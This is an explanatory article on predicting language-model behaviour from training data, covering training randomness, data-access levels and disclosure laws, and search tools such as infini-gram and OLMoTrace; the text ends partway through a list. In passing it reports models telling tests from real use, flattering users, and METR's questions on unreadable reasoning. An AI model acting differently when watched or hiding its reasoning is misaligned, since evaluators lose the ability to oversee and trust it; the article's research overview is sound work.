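# Predicting a language model's behaviour from its training data, and the limits set by randomness

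## What does it mean to predict a model's behaviour from its training data?

A language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text, called the prompt, one small piece at a time. An automatic procedure called training derives the rules for choosing each piece from a very large collection of text and other examples, called the training data. Predicting a model's behaviour from its training data means examining that data and stating what the resulting model will do, such as how often it will refuse a request, which facts it will get wrong, and whether it will agree with a user who is mistaken.

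Developers can inspect their own training data, but an outside researcher, who doesn't work for the developer, sees only what it releases. An outside researcher's predictions can fail because some of the data is missing, because nobody has a good method for predicting behaviour from data, or because training involves chance, so the same data can produce models that behave differently. Publishing more data would help with the first of these problems but not the last.

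### How developers train a model, and how it answers

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its results depend on another set of numbers, called weights. Large models have billions or even trillions of weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers don't know how to choose good weights in advance, so they start with random ones.

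Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next; an algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times. In the notation of Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, pretraining searches for weights that make the average of

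−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

over the training text as small as possible. The quantity is zero when the model gives the true next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

The formula gives a reason to expect data to predict behaviour. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the training text and the word "blue" follows it 30 times. A model that could represent any function would reach the formula's minimum by giving "blue" a probability of exactly 0.3 after that phrase, and likewise for every other phrase, so it would be a table of counts. Real models come close to this table only some of the time. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a public family of research models with up to 12 billion weights, with counts from their training text. On a sample that balanced short and long, rare and common strings, the match was almost perfect for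 20% of the strings. The table also has no entry for a prompt that is absent from the data, and a researcher predicting how a model will treat new users is mostly concerned with such prompts.

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

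*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models are fully open, meaning that the institute released the weights, the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next 100 billion tokens were chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion prepared the model for long documents. To make the version that reasons step by step, the team fine-tuned the model on worked examples, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. "The training data" of a modern model is therefore several datasets of very different sizes, used in a particular order. That order is part of the recipe, which is everything that defines a training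 run apart from the content of the data and the random choices. The recipe also includes the model's architecture, the proportions of the data mixture, the learning rate and the rules for scoring answers.

A model's weights stay fixed after training. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program then draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because each token added affects the probabilities of later ones, one different token near the start can lead to a quite different answer. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

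### Four kinds of prediction

Here, a prediction is a researcher's claim about what a model will do, which observation can then confirm or refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this scientific sense with the machine-learning one, in which researchers call any output of a model a "prediction". Predictions in the scientific sense come in four kinds, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

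The most modest kind of prediction concerns an average rate, such as how many answers to a thousand medical questions will contain an invented reference. A researcher can get this right without knowing which answers will contain one.

A claim about exactly what a model will write in reply to one prompt, on one occasion, is much stricter than a claim about its average behaviour. Individual answers can vary widely even when the average looks steady. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examined diffusion language models, a less common type that refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. Their overall scores could look stable when settings such as numerical precision changed, even though individual answers flipped between right and wrong.

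A counterfactual prediction is about how a model would behave if its developer had trained it on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define this precisely. Each training example gets an importance value, where 0 means the example is absent and 1 means it counts as usual, and w is the list of these values. The function f(w) is a measurement of the model trained on the adjusted data, such as its error on one test question. The researcher wants a quick formula that approximates f(w) without any training. Retraining would give the answer directly, but it is expensive. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues convert to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Few outsiders could afford that once, let alone for every hypothesis. But claims about causes depend on this kind of prediction.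 For example, the claim that a model flatters its users because of a certain set of forum posts implies that the same model trained without those posts would flatter them less.

The last kind is a forecast made before the model is trained. Its best-developed form is the scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to the results of small models and extend to a larger one. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used the results of Pythia models trained with less computation to forecast how often the largest one would solve test problems. The forecasts were useful as long as the models they were based on had used at least about a hundredth of the computation used for the largest. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) surveyed existing experiments and found that, more often than not, performance on a specific task followed no predictable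 law, even when the data was held the same.

Newer methods have reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to do the extrapolation, which cut the average error over 66 tasks to 1.99 percentage points, from 3.56 for a conventional curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addressed tests so hard that small models score zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. It gave the small models varying amounts of help to produce usable scores, and its median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. Both methods forecast scores on tests with known right answers, from the amount of computation or from how earlier scores developed. Neither involves working out what the training text contains, so forecasting that a certain dataset will produce a model that flatters people is a different task.

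### Predicting and explaining

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) argues that statisticians need to keep explanation and prediction apart, and traces the habit of treating them as the same thing to a 1948 work by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In Shmueli's terms, explanatory work tests a hypothesis about causes, while predictive work tries to get new observations right by whatever means. She shows that a wrong formula can predict better than the true one, because the true one may need quantities that a limited sample estimates poorly. To apply the distinction to language models, suppose that across many models the number of exclamation marks in the fine-tuning data correlated with how much each model flattered. The count would be a useful predictor, but deleting the exclamation marks might change nothing if they merely accompany the enthusiastic replies that cause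 the flattery.

It is also possible to explain a network without being able to predict its behaviour. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand networks best through the rules by which networks learn. This favours studying training over studying weights, but it also makes prediction from data look difficult. The learning rules fit on a few pages, but someone could have every image and label in a dataset described to them and still not grasp the whole. On this view, most of what makes one model different from another comes from data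 that nobody can summarise.

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard University, distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of a single unit inside a model that becomes active just before the model writes French. Increasing its activity may produce more French. This describes a mechanism but doesn't explain why training produced it, which she thinks researchers must know to predict future behaviour. Image classifiers, for example, often develop units that respond strongly to one category, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers prevented such units from forming during training. An observer who saw only the finished classifier would naturally but wrongly assume that it needed them.

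*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* suggests testing an explanation by the predictions it leads to. Its example is a translation system that handles gender badly. The system might use professions as a stand-in for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, but they lead to different predictions about unfamiliar sentences, so we can decide between them by testing the system on such sentences. Claims about training data can be tested the same way. We should have little confidence in an account of which documents caused a behaviour until it has been used to predict correctly what happens when the documents change.

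### The rival method: testing the finished model

A researcher who only wants to know how often a model does something can send it a thousand prompts and count how often the behaviour appears in the answers. This requires no knowledge of the training data or the rest of the training process, and it is hard to find a better way to estimate average rates.

A small trial can miss rare behaviour. A model may pass the trial and still give dangerous information somewhere among the billions of requests it handles after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities in a set of queries rise predictably as the set grows, so the researchers can extend the trend to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand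 times as many queries as they tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

Testing has other weaknesses that are harder to repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testing before release has become more difficult because models can tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently under test, the count doesn't reflect its behaviour in real use. Testing also requires a trained model, so it can't provide forecasts before training, and it doesn't directly show what other data would have produced. Prediction from data has the most to offer in these cases, and less when a researcher can freely question the finished model and observe its behaviour directly.

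### Three sources of variation

Chance enters at three points.

- Training randomness makes models differ although their data and recipe are the same, because the runs started from different initial weights, took the data in a different order or rounded their calculations differently.
- Sampling randomness makes one finished model give different answers to the same prompt, because the program draws each token at random.
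- Numerical nondeterminism makes the computed probabilities themselves vary slightly, because computers round, and adding the same numbers in a different order can round to a different result.

A starting number, the random seed, determines a program's random choices, so researchers can study the effects of initial weights and data order by changing seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained several models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights and took the standard deviation of their scores. It measured the effect of data order in the same way, with a separate set of runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured the effect of sampling by running nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics tests. It found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between repeats, and the largest were on the tests with the fewest questions.

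Ignoring training randomness can make a comparison between datasets unreliable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been judging one recipe worse than another from a single run of each, which assumes that a second run would give the same score. When the project repeated a recipe with new seeds, the scores varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.

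### The error that remains

Ilyas and Engstrom set out what training randomness does to prediction in one equation. Fix the data and the recipe. Let f be the measured behaviour of the model that a run happens to produce, so that f varies from run to run, and let f̂ be the researcher's prediction, which is the same whatever the run. Writing E for the average over runs,

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

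The expected squared error equals the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome over runs. This follows from writing f̂ − f as (f̂ − E[f]) + (E[f] − f), squaring the sum and averaging over runs. The cross term disappears because E[f] − f averages to zero.

The distance between the prediction and the average outcome is reducible error. Better data access or a better method can shrink it, and it reaches zero when the prediction equals the average. The variance is irreducible error, because it doesn't contain f̂ and so no choice of method affects it. Izzo similarly describes a training run as an expected model for the given data and size, plus noise from the random course of training.

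In practice, the reducible part of the error has two causes, a flawed method and a limited sample. The textbook formula that Shmueli quotes includes an extra term for the second. For example, a researcher who trains three small models to estimate the average outcome may use a sound method and still get the wrong answer because the sample is so small.

Whether the variance is irreducible also depends on what the researcher knows. Someone who has only the data and the training recipe can't remove it, but someone who also has the initial weights and the exact order of the data could in principle do so. Ilyas and Engstrom's own attribution method, MAGIC, fixes all such choices to estimate how one specific model would have changed with different training data.

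Suppose a developer trains many models on the same data with the same recipe. Half of the models agree with a user's false claim in 20% of their answers, and the other half do so in 80%. If predictions are judged by squared error, the best prediction of a model's rate from the data alone is the average over runs, 50%. Each model's true rate is still 30 percentage points away from that prediction, so the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. A researcher with a poorer method, who predicts 70%, adds a reducible error of 0.2² = 0.04, which raises the average squared error to 0.13.

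Now suppose the target is a single answer, counted as 1 if the model agrees with the false claim and 0 if it does not. Across all runs and draws, the chance of a 1 is one half, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of this, 0.09 comes from not knowing which sort of model the run produced. The other 0.16 comes from sampling. If a model has a rate of 20%, its answers have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variance is the same at a rate of 80%. The same limit applies to predictions about patients. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that even a perfect model makes errors when the outcome is yes or no and its probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

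| What the researcher has | Best prediction | Squared error for the model's rate | Squared error for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and recipe | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The finished model, after long testing | 20% or 80%, whichever is true | 0 | 0.16 |
| The finished model, the seed for its draws and identical arithmetic | The answer itself | 0 | 0 |

Collecting more answers from one model cannot reduce the expected squared error of the data-only prediction below 0.09. For the share of agreeing answers among n answers, the error is 0.09 + 0.16/n, where the first term comes from randomness in training and the second from randomness in sampling. With a hundred answers, the error is 0.0916, almost all of it from training. A short test of the model, by contrast, can show whether its rate is high or low, since a model with a rate of 20% would agree in ten or more of twenty answers only about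 once in 400 such tests.

Real runs can split in this way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave each copy's final layers new random weights, and continued training every copy on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they had not picked up the answer format, while another group scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Resetting the final layers takes less compute than training from scratch but is only a substitute for it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often full-scale runs split. The split did depend on the data and the recipe. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every copy scored around the level of guessing or better, and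 so did every copy of a model three times the size trained with 10% questions.

The data-only researcher can therefore do better than predicting a single number. In the invented example, no model that the developer obtains will match a prediction of "50%". The correct prediction is "20% or 80%, with even odds", which a researcher could in principle work out from the data and the recipe.

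## How much training data can outside researchers see?

A researcher would need both the training data and the training recipe to work out odds like these. The developers of the most capable models publish neither in full, but outsiders sometimes get part of the data or answers to questions about it. The table lists six levels of access, from least to most.

| Access | What the researcher can do | What the researcher can hope to predict |
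|---|---|---|
| None | Test the finished model | Average rates, but not the effect of different data |
| Summary | See the main sources and collection dates | Broad strengths and gaps, such as ignorance of recent events |
| Full documentation | See the proportions, filters and processing steps | Broad skills, by training small models on a similar mixture |
| Searchable index | Look up words and passages | Whether the model has met a given fact or test question |
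| Supervised queries | Have the developer run an approved program on private data | Whatever the program can measure |
| Full dataset | Read the data, change it and train on it | The effect of adding or removing documents, for those who can afford to retrain |

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Researchers who lacked information about a model's architecture or training could usually measure what the model did but not explain why. They often couldn't form hypotheses about its behaviour or draw conclusions from their experiments.

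### Closed models and open weights

With a closed model, a researcher sends text to a company's system and gets text back. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that this access is enough to show that some system can do a task, but that explaining the system's behaviour is much harder. One reason is that a company can change the model without changing its name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

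Another reason is that the product contains more than the language model. It may also include hidden instructions, web search and filters that block some answers. Suppose a researcher correctly predicts from the training data that a model will answer a certain medical question, but a filter blocks the answer. The prediction will look wrong, and an outside researcher has no reliable way to find out that the filter was responsible.

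Open-weight models largely solve both problems, because a researcher can download a fixed version and run it without the rest of the product. But most are released without their training data. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls such releases "open distribution" and says they prevent whole lines of research. Without the data, for example, researchers can't study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions.

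### Documentation and the law

The idea that datasets need standard documentation became prominent in 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet recording why its makers created it, what it contains and how they collected it. That year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman also proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe the people whose language the data contains, including their dialect and age. These descriptions allow some prediction of a system's behaviour. For example, if nearly all of a dataset's text comes from speakers of one dialect, a system trained on it will probably handle other dialects less well.

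Both proposals were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must list the large public datasets they used and up to the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, ranked by how much text each supplied. They don't have to list individual documents, and they can give the amount of data in broad ranges. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

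California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to the state's residents and requires a "high-level summary" of the training data covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by an advocacy group that supports the law, lists topics such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the volume of data, when it was collected, how it was processed, and the use of synthetic (program-generated) data. The law itself sets no penalty.

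Some of these topics are useful for prediction. The collection period indicates which events a model can't have learned about in training. If a developer used another model's answers as synthetic data, a researcher might look for that model's habits in the new one. Researchers can use the volume of data in a scaling law, but only if the developer states it precisely. A summary can't show whether the data contains many examples of people praising bad ideas, so it is little help in predicting how much a model will flatter its users. It also can't show whether a particular work is in the data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on one of her drawings. She may learn from a summary which dataset and dates to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable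 list of works.

CAIDP argues for the law partly on safety grounds. It says that removing certain data is probably the best protection against a model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed that data unless the developer discloses what it trained on. This argument supports full access more strongly than it supports AB 2013, because a developer could write in its summary that it removed dangerous biology papers and readers couldn't check how many it missed.

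xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that the law is too vague and unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The law firm Jones Walker stressed that he found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and did not rule on whether the law is constitutional.

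The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Other states may be reluctant to pass similar laws if xAI wins. If it loses, outsiders keep their right to a summary of the training data, though a summary is one of the lower levels of access.

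### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by the research centre Stanford CRFM, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Its third edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. The average score fell 17 points in a year to 41, according to the centre's page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Training data was again one of the areas where companies disclosed least.

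The fall partly reflects changes to the index itself, which revised its questions and raised its standards. But there are other signs that companies have become more secretive. Of the companies contacted for the index, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30% in 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but still scored only 32 and 26.

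Twenty of the questions concern data. For many of them, a company need only name its five largest sources of a certain kind, such as licensed data or data people wrote for training, so it could do well on them and still give outsiders little more than a summary. The two questions that matter more for prediction are whether any third party has direct access to the data and whether the company describes the data in enough detail for an outsider to replicate it.

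Under capabilities, the index also covers whether the developer reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to evaluate the model. Wan and colleagues found that no company disclosed this adequately. If a test's questions were in the training data, the model's score may reflect memory and overstate how well it will do on new questions.

### Asking questions of private data

Some developers might let outsiders search data that they're unwilling to publish. A searchable index is the simplest arrangement. OLMoTrace, for example, finds passages in the Olmo models' training text that match the models' answers word for word. Researchers can do more kinds of analysis through supervised queries, where they write a program and the developer decides whether to run it.

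EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested supervised queries together with OpenMined, which develops a tool for them called PySyft. EleutherAI played the developer and kept a dataset of over 200,000 documents on its own computers. The procedure had these steps:

1. The outside evaluator received mock data, with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a program to search the data and tested it on the mock version.
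3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could ask for changes.
4. After approving it, EleutherAI ran the program on the real data and inspected the results.
5. The evaluator received a summary of the results, without the documents themselves.

The evaluator had to find documents about three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. The program used a standard search formula that scores a document higher when a search term appears often in that document but in few others. EleutherAI knew which documents were relevant, so it could measure the search's precision (the share of the documents found that were relevant) and recall (the share of the relevant documents that were found).

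| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The search for "RSV" missed four in ten relevant documents, and about nine in ten of the documents it returned were irrelevant. EleutherAI suggests that "subtilis" worked best because it has fewer written variants. The search was good enough to establish whether the dataset contained the agents at all, which was its only aim, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much a model could learn about them from the data. With a real developer's data, an outsider wouldn't know which documents were relevant and so couldn't calculate either error rate. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to test their programs thoroughly on other data first. It also says that work remains on a way for evaluators to confirm that the query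 ran on the promised data.

The experiment also shows how much a published summary can leave out. EleutherAI describes the dataset in one sentence, as a mixture of ordinary web text, a collection of instructions and answers called OpenOrca, and a private dataset from the UK's AI Safety Institute with a lot of sensitive information about the three agents. A reader could predict from this that a model trained on the mixture would write much like the web, follow instructions and know something about the three agents, but not how much it would know about them, because the description gives no proportions. The searches gave some indication, since none of the three returned more than 0.03% of the documents, or about 60 out of 200,000.

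Even that figure doesn't establish what a model would learn. EleutherAI notes that large models can learn effectively from a few loosely related documents, so a small count isn't evidence that a model hasn't learned the material. Researchers would have to test a model trained on the data, and preferably compare it with one trained without those documents.

### Fully open models

When developers publish the whole dataset, outsiders can look for things that the documentation leaves out. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an opinion piece supporting California's law, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) recall that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. The researchers could find it only because the dataset was open to inspection, since no developer would knowingly list such material in a summary.

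Few language models are this open. Besides Olmo 3, they include Apertus and Marin. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in 2025 with its weights, checkpoints, training code and scripts for rebuilding its training data. Marin, a project led from Stanford University, goes further by also publishing its experiments while they are under way, including those that fail, so outsiders can see choices that a finished dataset doesn't record.

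These models are much less capable than the best closed ones. Size gives a rough idea of the gap. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, nearly 90 times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model. Stanford HAI describes even this model as still approaching the best American ones.

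Some behaviours may appear only in very capable models, and researchers can't trace them to documents in an open dataset that produced a weaker model. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers had given up projects on such behaviours because they couldn't get adequate access to suitable models.

### Working backwards from the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training data, researchers can try to infer something about the data from the weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tested this for fine-tuning, with access to the weights from before and after. Their method searches a large public collection for documents that would have had a similar effect, and doesn't reconstruct the original documents.

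Call the weights before fine-tuning θ₀ and the weights after it θ₁. For each public document x, the method calculates g(x), the direction in which training on x would push the original weights. It then looks for a set of documents B that makes

Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over the documents x in B,

as large as possible. The sum is large when the documents, taken together, push the weights in the direction that the real fine-tuning moved them. The method builds the set one document at a time. Simply taking the documents with the highest individual scores works badly, because they tend to resemble each other.

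In the main experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, on three classification tasks. Their method then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned model labelled each one. A new model trained on the selected passages did better than one trained on randomly chosen passages labelled the same way.

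| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The difference between the first two columns comes from the information in the weights. This information closes most of the gap to the real data on news topics, but less than half of it on the other tasks. The chosen passages were effective substitutes, but they resembled the originals only slightly more than random passages did. For news topics, their vocabulary overlap with the real data was 85%, compared with 82% for random passages. A researcher who read them would learn roughly what task the model was trained on, but could easily miss a few strange documents that caused a rare behaviour.

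The method is more promising when the real fine-tuning data has leaked into a public collection. The larger the leaked share of the collection, the closer the chosen documents came to the original data, so the method might help to locate the leaked data. But it cannot be used on a closed model, because it needs the weights from both before and after training. The experiments also provide little evidence about pretraining, which is far larger and whose starting weights developers seldom publish.

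### Using an open model as a stand-in

A researcher without access to a closed model's weights or data can study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar two models are in their answers and in what those answers depend on. It compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage containing the answer. For each model, the researchers recorded its leaning towards yes or no, calculated as

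log P(yes) − log P(no).

To find out what an answer depended on, the researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the leaning changed. They compared models using r², the squared correlation, which ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the leanings and 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence. When the researchers removed single words instead, r² for the effects fell to 0.17.

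Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text. Much of the agreement on leanings was agreement on which answer was right. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, r² for the leanings fell to 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the effects of removing a sentence. Among questions whose correct answer was no, r² was 0.41 for the leanings and 0.43 for the effects of removing a sentence.

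An open model can still help researchers work out what influenced a closed model's answer in individual cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence had most influenced GPT-4o. For about a third of the questions, Qwen's own answer depended strongly on a single sentence, and that sentence was also the most important one for GPT-4o 82% of the time. Guessing at random would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence by counting the words it shared with the question would have been right 63% of the time. For the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Researchers can tell which group a question belongs to from the open model alone, so they know when its guesses are more reliable.

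The experiment leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from training data. It traced answers to sentences in the prompt, not to training documents. None of the stand-ins was fully open, and the experiment included only closed models that reveal some of their token probabilities, which excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families. All the tasks were classification. We don't yet know whether data that makes Olmo flatter its users would have a similar effect on a leading closed model, and the differences between the models in this simple test are a reason to be cautious about assuming it would.

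### Opening the research itself

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate the development of advanced AI. The plan includes "total research transparency", which would make almost all AI research public as it happens, including code, experiments and training runs. But model weights and a significant part of the training data would stay inside the datacentres.

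Researchers would therefore study the data where it is stored. Anyone could buy computing time in the datacentres where companies train their models, run experiments on checkpoints, or ask an AI system to search the internal records and write a report. All outgoing information would share a limit of about one megabyte per second, mainly to prevent anyone from stealing the weights, but the limit would also keep large datasets inside. At roughly four bytes a token, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about nine months to transfer, even if nobody else used the connection.

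For prediction, this plan would be more useful in some ways than a published dataset, because outsiders could also see the recipe and test their claims on the models themselves. A drawback is that the plan puts some datasets in a store that no person can view directly, and researchers often find problems in data by reading documents they had no specific reason to search for.

The case for the plan draws on the experience of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member describes preparing a report on the risk that companies could lose control of their AI systems. METR had to justify every request in advance by showing a clear connection to that risk. It could ask specific questions, such as whether a model did its reasoning in a form that people can't read, but not open-ended ones such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and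 communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove whatever they chose before publication. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the information. A friend of the staff member compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain a model's behaviour, because the cause may be something nobody thought to ask about. Supervised queries have the same problem, since a program can count documents about influenza only after someone has decided that influenza matters.

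Developers have several reasons to resist opening their training data to outsiders. Their datasets and methods give them an advantage over competitors, as xAI argued in court. Training data can also contain personal information, and EleutherAI names privacy among developers' legitimate concerns. Publishing a dataset may mean republishing copyrighted books and articles, and disclosing its contents may help copyright owners sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Letting outsiders search the data inside the datacentre would avoid republishing it, but copyright owners could presumably search it too.

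Transparency could also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project estimates very roughly that 67% of advances in AI methods would leak under total research transparency, compared with 14% under a regime designed for secrecy. It accepts this risk because it considers badly designed regulation more dangerous than secret projects, and it expects regulation to improve when independent experts can examine the evidence. Planned Obsolescence agrees with the aim but admits that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and lose the United States much of its lead over China. It expects a more limited system in which outside auditors, some working inside the companies, do the checking.

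## What do searches and counts of the training text predict?

A researcher who has the full training dataset, or a searchable index of it, can search for a phrase and count how often it appears without training a model. These counts predict a good deal about which passages and facts a model will remember, and they can improve forecasts of its test scores. They are much less useful for predicting behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as flattery.

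### Making trillions of tokens searchable

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the text once in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine built on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the text. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the engine takes the five pieces that run from each word to the end, sorts them alphabetically, and stores the position where each one starts.

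| Piece, in alphabetical order | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| cat saw the dog | 2 |
| dog | 5 |
| saw the dog | 3 |
| the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| the dog | 4 |

Sorting puts all the pieces that begin with a given phrase next to each other, like the two that begin with "the", so the engine can count them from the positions of the first and last. It finds each of these two pieces by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. In a list of a trillion entries, each search takes about 40 steps.

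The real engine sorts tokens instead of words. Its index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its position. One computer built the index for a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and counting a phrase in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

The engine can also predict text purely by counting. It finds the longest run of words at the end of a passage that also appears in the data, and counts what came next there. This resembles the table of counts that a perfectly trained model would reproduce, but it can also handle unfamiliar passages by falling back on a shorter run. Liu, Min and colleagues tested the method on human-written documents kept out of the index. It gave the true next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a conventional method that uses only the last few tokens. When at least the last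 15 tokens matched the data, the figure rose above 75%. The method was good at finishing common phrases and long names but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

### Tracing an answer to matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies infini-gram to a model's own answers. For the largest Olmo 2 model, it searches all 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including the data from the later training stages. It works in five steps:

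1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the data, ignoring any that lies inside a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the smallest products. These tend to be long or contain unusual words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens.
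3. Fetch up to ten passages from the data that contain each remaining stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
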